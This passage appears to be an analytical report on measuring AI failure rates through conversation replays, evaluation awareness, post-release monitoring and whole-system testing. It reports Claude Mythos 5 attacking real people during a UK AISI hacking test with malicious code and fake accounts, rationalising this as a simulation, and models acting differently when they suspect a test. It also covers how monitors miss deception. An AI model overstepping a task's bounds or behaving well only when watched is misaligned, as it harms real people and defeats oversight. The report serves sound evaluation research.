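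OpenAI does not expect replays to measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of a million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of including such a failure. Oversampling risky conversations and weighting the results could help, but not if the failure depends on a tool or ability that nobody used in the old conversations.

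### How often models can recognize a test

Scenarios from real conversations are also harder to recognize as tests. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each one was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any mention of who might be overseeing it.

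| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy labels the transcript a test | 98.9 to 100 percent | 5.38 percent |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2 to 26.8 percent (alignment tests only) | 0.018 percent |
| Reasoning considers oversight | 62 to 76 percent (alignment tests only) | 0.12 percent |

All three rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real conversations. OpenAI reports that the separate copy labeled 5.1 percent of replays as tests. However, GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations in this experiment, and a new model might be more likely to detect that the earlier replies in a conversation are not its own.

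The figures in the first row show that a model can identify a test when asked, not that it was thinking about one while it worked. The separate copy relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". In most runs, even of alignment tests, the model's reasoning did not mention an alignment test. When it did, an AI monitor was more likely than in replayed conversations to judge that the thought had affected the model's decisions. This is indirect evidence of an effect on behavior, since it depends on how the monitor interprets the model's reasoning.

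### Whether awareness changes behavior

A test can overestimate a model's failure rate if the model thinks the people in the test scenario are simulated, because it may do things to them that it would not do to real people. But a model that thinks somebody is checking its ethics may behave better than usual, which leads the test to underestimate the rate.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating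 alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 had called the people it attacked "personas", so it might have attacked them only because it thought they were part of the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They returned the model to the moment before it submitted the malicious code, this time with simulated tools. On long tasks, a model has to work from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary that indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet.

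After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section to the summary that told it not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also often attacked where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people.

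A belief that the target was simulated therefore does not seem to explain why Mythos 5 attacked. The model often justified its attacks with this belief, but its reasons for holding it were poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although human programmers who use AI assistants keep such files too. All the bad arguments the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which suggests that the model was trying to justify continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. Their own experiment was simulated, though, and Mythos 5 may sometimes have noticed this.

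The second belief may matter more for newer models. In a larger test, the researchers put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 percent | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 percent | Out of scope or harmful |
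| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 percent | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 percent | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 percent | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 percent | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 percent | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 percent | Practical obstacles |

The two models that made no attempts gave different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack in exercises where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the reason testers would hope for, but the newer Claude models also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. In the replays of the incident, such suspicions generally led models not to attack.

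Better training and better recognition of tests would both produce this pattern. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation. To settle the question, researchers would have to vary how strongly one model suspects it is being tested while keeping everything else the same. AISI compared different models instead.

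GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent rate, by contrast, may be higher than it would be on the real internet, because in 89 percent of runs its reasoning stated that the tool responses were made up. However, the attacks also broke the rules of the simulated exercise.

### Why more scenarios do not remove the bias

If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, its measured failure rate is a mixture of two rates:

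measured rate = s × (rate when it recognizes a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose that a model recognizes the test in 90 percent of trials, and that it fails 0.1 percent of the time when it judges that it is being tested and 1 percent of the time otherwise. Its measured failure rate will be about 0.19 percent. If it mistakes 5 percent of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in deployment will be about 0.96 percent, or about five times the measured rate.

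| Trials | Typical 95 percent interval | Rate in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 to 0.28 percent | 0.96 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18 to 0.20 percent | 0.96 percent |

More trials only make the wrong answer more precise, because each new scenario is as easy to recognize as the old ones.

Testers could instead count only the trials in which the model did not recognize the test, but there may be too few of them. If a model recognizes 99 percent of 500 scenarios, about five remain. Passing all five would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate on such scenarios is below about 45 percent. The five might also be unusually easy, or the model might have recognized them without mentioning it. Scenarios that look like real use help more, because the model recognizes fewer of them as tests.

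### What monitoring after release can measure

Monitoring real conversations avoids most of this bias, and large products have enough of them to measure quite rare failures. If a random sample of 700,000 conversations, the size of the GPT-5.4 sample, contains no failures of a given kind, the upper confidence bound on their rate is about 1 in 230,000. A behavior with a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would occur about 246 times in such a sample, with a standard error of 6 percent of the rate. At 2.2 per 100,000, it would occur about 15 times, with a standard error of 25 percent of the rate.

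Monitoring can also reveal problems that take time to develop. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before allowing wider internal use of the model as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviors emerged only after the review, in monitored use. The paper argues that control should depend mainly on gradual release and live monitoring rather than on pre-release tests.

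Monitoring still relies on a judge. Williams and colleagues used the same judge before and after release, so a good match between forecast and outcome does not show that the judge was right. If the judge missed half of all lies about tools, the forecast and observed rates would both be half the true rate, and the forecast would look just as accurate.

Deception is especially hard to detect because a monitor often has to find the intent in the model's reasoning. Future models might reason less openly, and a current model's faulty reasoning can mislead the monitor as well as the model itself. Järviniemi and colleagues write that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behavior in one of the company's incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

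A search can also miss failures if it leaves out relevant transcripts. In July 2026, Anthropic found three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during hacking tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident.

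Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from its own tests and training. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the four known incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but a method that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

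Samples of user conversations also have gaps, often for good privacy reasons. The GPT-5 study covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and other companies' products built on the models. If, for example, the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 in a sample that represents 60 percent of use, but 1 in 1,000 in the rest, the overall rate is 4.6 times the measured one. The rates might well differ, because businesses give the model their own instructions and people may prefer temporary chats for sensitive subjects.

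Results also become outdated quickly. Over four GPT-5 models, the measured rate of hateful content went from 11.4 per 100,000 replies to 38.0, then 17.8, then 39.0. A typical rate also varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI adjusted the models' instructions during these periods, so users were not the only cause of the variation. Williams and colleagues suggest basing forecasts on the most recent conversations, but warn that new tools, world events or seasonal habits can still make these unrepresentative. A developer who reports a rate from monitoring should therefore state the dates, model version and kinds of use it covers.

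### Whether the model or the whole system behaves well

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that good behavior in use belongs to the whole system and not to the model alone. They write the behavior of a deployed system as:

B = f(M, S, C)

Testing a model alone can't determine how it will behave in deployment unless the system around it and the context stay fixed or don't affect its behavior. The system is everything built around the model, such as instructions, memory, tools and the user interface. The context includes the users, the task and the people who oversee the system.

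The errors in OpenAI's forecasts support this argument. GPT-5.4 behaved differently in the replay than in the product even when it continued the same conversations, so the difference came mainly from the setup around the model. In the formula, S changed while M and most of C stayed the same.

One objection to testing whole systems is that only tests of models are practical on a large scale. Every product has its own instructions, tools and users, so tests of whole systems wouldn't let anyone compare one company's model with another's. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that comparison matters, but reply that a test with easily compared results may still measure the wrong thing. They suggest testing every model in the same few standard setups, which makes comparison possible, although a standard setup will match some products much better than others.

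When companies measure their products in use, they mostly track clicks, speed, repeat visits and completed tasks, which show whether a product serves the company's goals. A chatbot that flatters its users could score well on all of these. This is the reply to another objection, that companies already measure their products and don't need researchers to design tests for them. Vishwarupe and colleagues would accept a stronger form of the objection, that researchers should standardize what companies already do.

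OpenAI's monitoring covers more than they describe, since it counts lies about tools and encouragement of emotional reliance. But the judge labels one reply at a time, so the labels would not show whether users could check what the model told them or whether anyone corrected a mistake later in the conversation.
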